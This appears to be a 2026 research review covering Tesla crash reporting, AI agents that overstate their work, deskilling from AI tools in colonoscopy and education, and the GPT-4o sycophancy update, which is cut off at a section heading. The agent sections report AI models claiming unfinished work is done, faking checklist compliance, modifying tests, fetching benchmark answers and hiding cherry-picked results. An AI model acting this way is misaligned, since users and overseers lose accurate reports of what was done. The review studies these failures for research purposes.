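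Both investigations appear to still be open, and reports of deaths have continued. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police described a driver who had lost control, but Tesla's report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from the same federal records. A system can be engaged without having caused the crash, and Tesla's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

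### Crash reports without miles

These records exist because a federal order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes. The maker of a Level 2 system must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. The thresholds are lower for systems that drive without supervision, where property damage alone can be enough.

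An amendment to the order that took effect in June 2025 required companies to report the most serious crashes within five days and the rest monthly. It ended the requirement for most duplicate reports and scheduled updates. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. Tesla's report on the New Jersey crash in August shows that reporting continued after that date. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the account of what happened.

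The number of reports a company files depends on its crash rate, the miles its customers drive with the system on, and the share of crashes it learns about. Suppose maker A's cars crash once every 10 million miles, cover a billion miles, and transmit data that reveal 90% of crashes. Maker A files 90 reports. Maker B's cars crash twice as often but cover only 200 million miles, and maker B learns of a quarter of its 40 crashes, mostly from customers, so it files 10 reports. Maker A files nine times as many reports even though its cars crash half as often per mile. NHTSA warns against such comparisons because the order does not require companies to report miles driven, and companies vary widely in their ability to detect crashes.

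Tesla's own statistics have related weaknesses. The company says FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked for proof (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that Tesla does not learn of every crash, or even every severe one, because a car may have no phone signal or a broken antenna. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to police set off an airbag. Comparing airbag crashes in Teslas with all police-reported crashes in other cars would make Teslas look more than five times safer even if the true crash rates were the same.

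A fair comparison would also need similar roads, weather, drivers and cars. People may switch the system on for easy stretches and take over for difficult ones, which would make the software look safer than it is. Because FSD requires supervision, a low crash rate could show that the software and a driver together are safer than a driver alone, but not that the software alone is safer.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Investigators could use these figures to calculate crash rates for each mode, but they would still have to account for where and when people used it.

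## Coding and research agents that overstate their work

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and work through many steps without help. Programmers and researchers give agents jobs that would take a person hours or days. These users may see only the agent's own account of what it did, and checking everything would use up much of the time saved.

Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 1,106 employed American adults and found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. Most of those outputs may have been good. But workers who change this little could also accept unfinished work if an agent's report makes it sound finished.

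### Stopping early and reporting success

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes agents that overstate their work. Greenblatt worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large jobs, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the harder parts, and they played down or left out problems. On very hard jobs they quite often cheated, and their reports did not make this clear.

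In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines and got error messages, but reported that the job was done.

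Precautions helped only partly. Greenblatt gave agents a checklist and blocked them from stopping until they output a sentence confirming they had completed it. Sometimes they output the sentence without completing the checklist. Some blamed a lack of time, though they had no time limit. A second AI could review the work, but it sometimes believed the first agent's write-up and overrated the work. Reviewers did best when Greenblatt told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Measures tailored to specific problems solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

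### How far one user's experience goes

This is mainly one person's experience with two models, and Greenblatt did not count failures systematically. Greenblatt mentions cheating rates well above 50% on some kinds of task, but says these may not apply elsewhere. The agents often ran unsupervised for long periods on jobs that were unusually hard to do or to check. Greenblatt expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary code. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, overstated its work less.

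Other users replied to Greenblatt's post with similar stories. One said that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then called the failed test an old problem, almost never checking whether that was true. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude and found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the real errors. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to reply to such a post, so these stories don't show how common the problem is.

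Researchers had feared that models this capable would deceive their developers as part of a plan. In a reply to the post, an employee of an AI company argued that current models do not do this and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes, but was less sure that they never cover them up deliberately. The post attributes the behaviour to a jumble of learned habits, not to a hidden plan. Another reader pointed out that human employees also hide failures to look competent, and that an AI model's habits may be easier to change than an organisation's.

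### How training could reward looking finished

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. On a task that is hard to check, such as a research summary, work that only looks finished can score as well as finished work. It is usually easier to produce, and skipping a hard part avoids an error that the grader might notice. Training then reinforces the shortcut, and the model keeps taking it when it works for real users, much as raters' approval can teach a chatbot to flatter.

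Suppose a program's specification has ten requirements, and the developer's automatic tests cover six of them. An attempt gets full marks if it passes all six tests and no marks otherwise.

| What the agent does | Tests passed, out of 6 | Requirements met, out of 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds everything correctly | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Builds the six tested parts and skips the rest | 6 | 6 | 1 |
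| Builds everything, with a mistake in one tested part | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an example of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. An agent needs to know or guess the tests to do it. Skipping the untested parts is simpler, and it can score better than attempting the whole job. For example, if there is an 80% chance that all six tested parts work, and each of the other four has a 5% chance of breaking one of them, an agent that builds all ten gets full marks only 65% of the time (0.80 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>), compared with 80% for an agent that builds only the six.

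A rater who reads the agent's report can correct this or make it worse. For example, an honest report that six of ten parts are finished might score 0.6, while a false claim to have finished all ten scores 1 if the rater believes it and 0 if not. If the rater catches a share *q* of false claims, they score 1 − *q* on average, so training favours them unless the rater catches more than 40%. If the rater also deducts a point for each false claim caught, the average falls to 1 − 2*q*, and the rater needs to catch only a little more than 20%. As with wrong answers on benchmarks, a penalty can make honest reports score higher on average even when the grader misses most of the false claims.

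A researcher who replied to Greenblatt has produced this effect on a small scale. A model played a game of linking words that appear together in common phrases. Training taught it to get a higher score from an AI grader by stressing how common its phrases were, even when they were not. This supports the mechanism but does not prove that the same thing happened to Claude. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's training tasks and infers the cause from the agents' behaviour.

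### Agents that game the tests

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warn that agents can use their tools to cheat when researchers test them. In one such test, SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix bugs in real software. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, and the corrected code is public. OpenAI's o3 sometimes downloaded the latest version of the software to see how someone else had fixed the bug. NIST, the center's parent agency, published part of a record in which o3 described such a download as "a lesson".

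A programmer at work should look up an existing fix. Doing so on a benchmark counts as cheating only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can find the fix itself. Changing the test is harder to excuse. According to NIST, the testing organisation METR saw models raise their scores by modifying tests or the code that scored them. Another tester, Scale AI, caught models searching for benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

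Tasks that cannot be solved honestly give a cleaner measure of cheating, because any apparent success must involve it. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, in which the model gamed about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models had a similar rate, which suggests that greater ability had not removed the tendency. Real jobs are seldom impossible, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

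### Inflated results in a research trial

Epoch AI tested whether newer agents can do research, and some of them misreported what they had achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

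On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method is useless. Both agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

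Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye say the statements were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored best by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training, but it did not mention SDPO as its source. The trial covered one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how common overselling is in general. It is useful because the researchers could compare each report with a full record of the work.

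### Scores on Epoch's own work

A second Epoch project gave agents jobs that Epoch's own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarizes the October round, in which six models each did 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, broken down into a list of separate requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average.

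An agent that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean that it can do 65% of the job. The work on every task would still have needed revision. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent judge whether its job is done.

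These scores measure the quality of the work, not the honesty of the report, so an agent could meet 65% of the requirements and say openly which ones it had missed. One failure from October does concern reporting. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had told users they could delegate tasks to the model and trust its judgment.

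### When programmers misjudged the benefit

People can also overestimate what AI has done for them even without a misleading report. The best-known evidence, now dated, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial for METR in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

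METR (2026) published results from a second experiment in February. A negative figure in the table means that programmers worked faster with AI.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

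METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than the later figures suggest. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

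The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore not evidence about agents in December 2026. By November, METR judged that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The gap of about 40 percentage points between what users believed and what the trial measured is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value to their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that gap. The 2025 trial did not test whether the AI tools' manner caused the misjudgment. One possible explanation is the pattern Greenblatt describes, in which work seems to go well until someone looks closely.

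### Misalignment or lack of skill

Some of these failures may come from a lack of skill that more training would remove. An agent that cannot tell whether its work is good will sometimes sincerely praise bad work. Agents do worst on open-ended work, where even people find it hard to judge quality. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies, each of which had agents work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In Owen and Bye's trial, even models that knew about SDPO could not match it.

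Both explanations predict that agents will fail most on hard-to-check tasks, so this pattern is not enough to decide between them. A grader that cannot recognize good work will reward work that only looks good, and will also fail to teach the skill. Agents' mistakes also tend to make their work look better than it is, but that is not enough either, because anyone who overlooks their own errors will give too favourable a report, whatever their motives.

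Researchers could tell the two apart by testing whether an agent can identify problems that its report leaves out. They could give agents jobs with known gaps, collect the reports, and then ask each agent what is unfinished. They would need to ask the same question about finished jobs, because agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one. If an agent names the real gaps and does not invent others, it had the skill to report them. The researchers could then retrain the model with a reward for accurate reports and none for better work. If false claims fell while the quality of the work stayed the same, that would show that the original reward had been the problem.

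Nobody seems to have run this full experiment on a leading model, but there is evidence on its first part. Greenblatt's agents typically admitted at once that they had not followed all the instructions, and Fable 5 knew what its reruns were for. Those cases look like misalignment. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit looks more like poor scientific judgment, since nothing suggests it had noticed the flaw.

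If AI ability stopped improving, poor judgment would remain, but developers could still reduce false reports by changing what they reward. They have a reason to, because customers complain about unfinished code. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced on jobs equally demanding for the models of the day, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Anthropic said that its next model, Opus 4.7, had improved on many of the points in the post.

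Greenblatt expects the problem to last longest on work that experts themselves struggle to judge, where a rater would catch few false claims. One reply suggested grading such work later. Perhaps nobody can tell whether a strategy memo is sound when it is written, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed.

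## Skills after the tool is removed

Catching an AI tool's error in a scan reading, a legal brief or a program takes skill. If people lose that skill by using the tool, or never acquire it, more errors will get through. The direct test is to take the tool away and see how well people do.

Colonoscopy has produced the most data. An endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and software can now mark possible growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Specialists judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates protect their patients better against bowel cancer.

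### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software ran automatically on randomly chosen days and stayed off on the others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

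In a before-and-after comparison, any other change at the same time can look like an effect of the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with the software on, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with equally careful searches. Adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

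With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would lower both later rates, and so would a loss of skill if the software made up for only part of it.

The fall also varied by clinic, with two dropping by 8.4 and 12.1 points and the other two by 0.8 and 3.8. The first two started with the highest rates, and UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* presents this as a sign that top performers are most at risk. But a clinic with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway. This could explain why some clinics fell further than others, though it explains the fall across all four less well.

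Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when working without the software. They also argue that the skills of such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. That argument also makes it less likely that the software destroyed an ability so quickly. A lapse of attention seems more plausible, and someone who searches less carefully may still know how to search well. The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and did not find fewer cancers (six before and eight after), so most of the growths they missed were probably less serious.

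### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that was 5 mm or larger.

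| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group's average is misleading. It suggests that the group kept more than half of its gain, but three of the seven members, all with below-average rates from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. If every member had returned to their original rate, the group's average for that phase would still have been 35.8%. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found neither a gain nor a loss.

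The experienced group found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced group reached the last phase about two years into the study on average, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

A study from Japan found no decline either. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed the software in half of one centre's examination rooms and tracked results for three years. They analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them done without the software. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Those who started with detection rates of 25% or more improved when working without the software, and the others stayed level.

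An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study left out beginners and that its team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were experienced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for people to improve through practice. A level or rising rate therefore does not rule out some harm from the software.

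| Study | Examinations without the software | Software still in use at other times? | What counted as a find | Odds ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 795 before, 648 after | Yes, on other days | An adenoma or cancer | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | No | A polyp of at least 5 mm, measured by eye | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |
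| Okumura and colleagues | 2,356 over three years | Yes, in other rooms | An adenoma | No decline over time |

An odds ratio of 0.69 means the odds of a find after the software arrived were 69% of the odds before. For the experienced Norwegians, who most resemble the Polish endoscopists, the ratio was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range overlaps the Polish one between 0.76 and 0.89. At the Polish starting rate of 28.4%, an odds ratio in the overlap would mean a fall of about 2 to 5 percentage points, so a modest loss is consistent with both results.

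The studies also differed in their patients. The Polish and Japanese studies excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up 13% of the Norwegian patients and seldom had large polyps. Okumura and colleagues excluded several other groups and analysed only about a quarter of the centre's 18,962 patients.

Timing may matter most. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the software, as a lapse of attention would. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies.

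### Letters about the studies

Several doctors wrote to the journal about the Polish results. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who lets software spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. This is reasonable in principle, but the Polish study had no data on how the endoscopists used their time, so it can't show whether they did anything better than before.

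Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who contributed to the same exchange, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. They fear that trainees who learn this way will never develop an expert's search pattern. In reply, three of the Polish study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and agreed that it needs confirmation. Sánchez also treats the Polish result as a signal, not proof.

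A second dispute concerns the Japanese study. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. They added that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to have much affected whether anyone saw them, and that hidden differences between the patients seemed a more likely cause.

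If 47 cancers were divided at random between two groups of equal size, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would happen about one time in 25, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. The dispute also shows a weakness in the adenoma detection rate, which the Polish and Japanese studies used. An endoscopist could maintain a good rate by finding many tiny growths while getting worse at finding the few that matter. The Norwegian study largely avoided this problem by counting only polyps of at least 5 mm.

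### What a decisive trial would need

A better trial would randomly assign endoscopists, or whole hospitals, to work with or without the software for a year or more. Both groups would do some examinations without it before, during and after that period. Comparing the groups would remove the effect of changes that affected both, such as a suspended screening programme, and the later examinations would show whether any loss of skill fades. The researchers would need similar patients throughout, laboratory results for each growth, and a record of how long each endoscopist spent looking.

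The trial would also have to be large. It would need about 3,400 unassisted examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more once the analysis accounts for the fact that results from the same person tend to be similar.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, show that research on a large scale is possible. Using more than 330,000 colonoscopies, they compared 42 American veterans' facilities randomly chosen to receive the software with 97 that had not yet received it. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second, so rates can change without the software. The study measured the effect of having the software available. They write that the effect on endoscopists' own skill "remains undetermined".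 Switching the software off on random days at half of such facilities, and testing the rest over the same period, would do much to settle the question.

### Skills that never form

An experienced endoscopist who gets careless has earlier skills to recover, but a trainee who has always worked with a machine may never have learned to work without one. Trials can test the effect on trainees more easily than the effect on experts, because beginners learn measurable amounts in a short time.

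*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes one such trial with programmers, sponsored by Anthropic. According to DevClass (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers did two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a 14-question quiz. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding faults in code (Anthropic). The assistant saved about two minutes on a 25-minute job, a difference that could have been chance.

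Some people used the assistant and still learned. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more on a quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been keener or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured only what people learned in a single session, and those who scored badly might have caught up later.

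Bastani and colleagues tested the tool's design in a school trial. They randomly assigned about a thousand high-school mathematics students to practise with no AI, with ordinary GPT-4, or with a guarded version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the trial in a review of the evidence.

| Tool during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later examination without AI, compared with no AI |
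|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 limited to hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

This is stronger evidence than the programmers' habits because the researchers decided who got which tool. The guarded version avoided most or all of the harm, but it didn't raise examination results, even though practice scores improved hugely. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both groups had learned.

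Later trials found different average effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports several trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After losing access to AI, people who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

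*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that, among 211 students, access to AI in a study session raised scores on a later test taken without it. A smaller gain remained a week afterwards. Students with access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the result. The gains were concentrated among students who used the AI to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had it.

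If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the assisted group would have ranked around the 23rd percentile of the unassisted group in the programming trial, the 34th in Liu and colleagues' trials and the 61st in Contractor and Reyes'. The tasks and tests differed, so these figures don't give an overall average. In all three, help that replaced a person's own thinking was associated with worse results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same association with logic puzzles, using tests without AI before and after.

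Most of these tests came within hours or days. In one exception from Fan's review, students took a surprise test 45 days later, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in the traditional way. Another study, of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, found that students spent less time on problems a chatbot could solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests. Students handing over their work to chatbots would explain this pattern, but other changes over the same years could have contributed. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population. The controlled trials are small, and the companies with millions of conversations don't know what their users learned.

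The harm comes partly from design. Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as optimized for instant and complete answers. Students rating a homework assistant will probably prefer one that gives the answer, and preference training on those ratings would work against their interest in learning. This case meets the test for misalignment better than most other cases of over-reliance. The guarded tutor in the school trial ran on the same model with different instructions, so companies could offer one without further advances in AI. It is unclear whether students would choose it over a rival that simply gives answers.

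### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill is not always a harm. Lenharo (2026) notes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but few want to go back to paper maps. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes a surgeon, Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without opening it.

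Chehade's example depends on the technology getting better. If it stopped improving, the complications that the tool cannot handle today would remain, and someone would still need the old skill.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a skilled user catches 70% of its errors but would be wrong in 6% of cases working alone. If the user never rejects a correct answer, 3 errors get through in every 100 cases, half as many as the user would make alone. If years of use then reduce the share of errors the user catches to 20%, 8 errors get through, more than the user once made alone. But if the tool had meanwhile improved until it was wrong in only 2% of cases, the lost skill would hardly matter, because even someone who accepted every answer would make fewer errors than before. The case for letting a skill go is therefore much stronger when the tool is still improving.

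The skill people lose may be the one they need to check the tool's work. In the programming trial, assisted engineers did worst at finding faults. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators who have to take over from a machine.

Tools can also become unavailable. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila examined accountants who had lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade. The accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study suggests that an organisation may not discover that its staff have lost a skill until it needs that skill. However, the system did not use AI, and a study of one group can't show how common such forgetting is.

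How much this matters depends on how often people work without the tool. Say software raises the detection rate by *g* points when it is on, and the habit of using it lowers the rate by *l* points when it is off. If *s* is the share of examinations with the software on, patients gain overall when

*s·g* > (1 − *s*)·*l*, or *s* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points from 20 randomized trials. The software would have to be on in at least 43% of examinations for that gain to offset a 6-point loss in the rest. But they also suspect that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost some skill by using the software on other patients. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, the true gain over their earlier performance would be only 2.1 points, and the threshold would rise to 74%.

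Losing the skill could still do harm at a hospital that uses the software every time. The loss would never show in the hospital's detection rate, which makes this the best case for the argument that the skill is obsolete, but the software does not look for everything. In the veterans' study, it increased the detection of adenomas but not of other lesions. Endoscopists who had learned to wait for a mark could miss more of those other lesions even with the software always on.

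The argument does hold for some tools that stay below expert level. Sometimes people can catch a tool's errors without the skill it replaced. A driver directed down a closed road by a navigation system can see the barrier without knowing how to read a map, and loses only a few minutes. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists without remembering any case law. A skill may also be dispensable for users who were never good enough at it to catch the machine's mistakes, provided the machine does better than they would alone. And sometimes a small group can keep a rare skill on everyone's behalf, if the people who need help can recognize that they need it and get it in time.

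Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at a conference which skills clinicians need to retain. On this reasoning, hospitals should first preserve the skills needed to notice a dangerous error that nothing else would reveal.

### Practice without the tool

The most common proposal for preserving skills is regular practice without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for qualified staff as well. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, since a good assisted score can hide a decline in unaided skill. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

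The Polish study is a reason to doubt that regularly working without the tool is enough to preserve skills. The software was off on random days, so the endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it after it was introduced. If the decline was real, it happened despite more unassisted work than most practice schemes would provide. But these were ordinary working days, and the endoscopists got no feedback on their performance. Practice with feedback might work better, but none of the three colonoscopy studies tested it. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

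Besides limiting an AI tutor to hints, teachers and software companies can have the learner do the task and the AI comment on it. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation, which is a large gain.

Making people do more of the thinking can also go too far. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that users delegated less of their thinking to an assistant when they received feedback on it. But in a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan cites, beginners who received only prompts to reflect often did nothing with them. Students given both prompts and direct advice were more than twice as likely to revise their work (27.5% against 12.1%).

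Examinations without AI would at least show who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced ban on AI. Among most users, those who showed signs of relying heavily on AI improved more slowly. This wasn't true among users who had reached the major international contests, which forbid AI. One explanation is that people who use AI to support their practice are more likely to qualify for these contests than people who use it as a substitute. The study only observed users, so it can't show that expecting a test without AI would change how anyone practises.

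## The GPT-4o update and experiments on flattering chatbots

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with its user too readily. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

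### What changed in training

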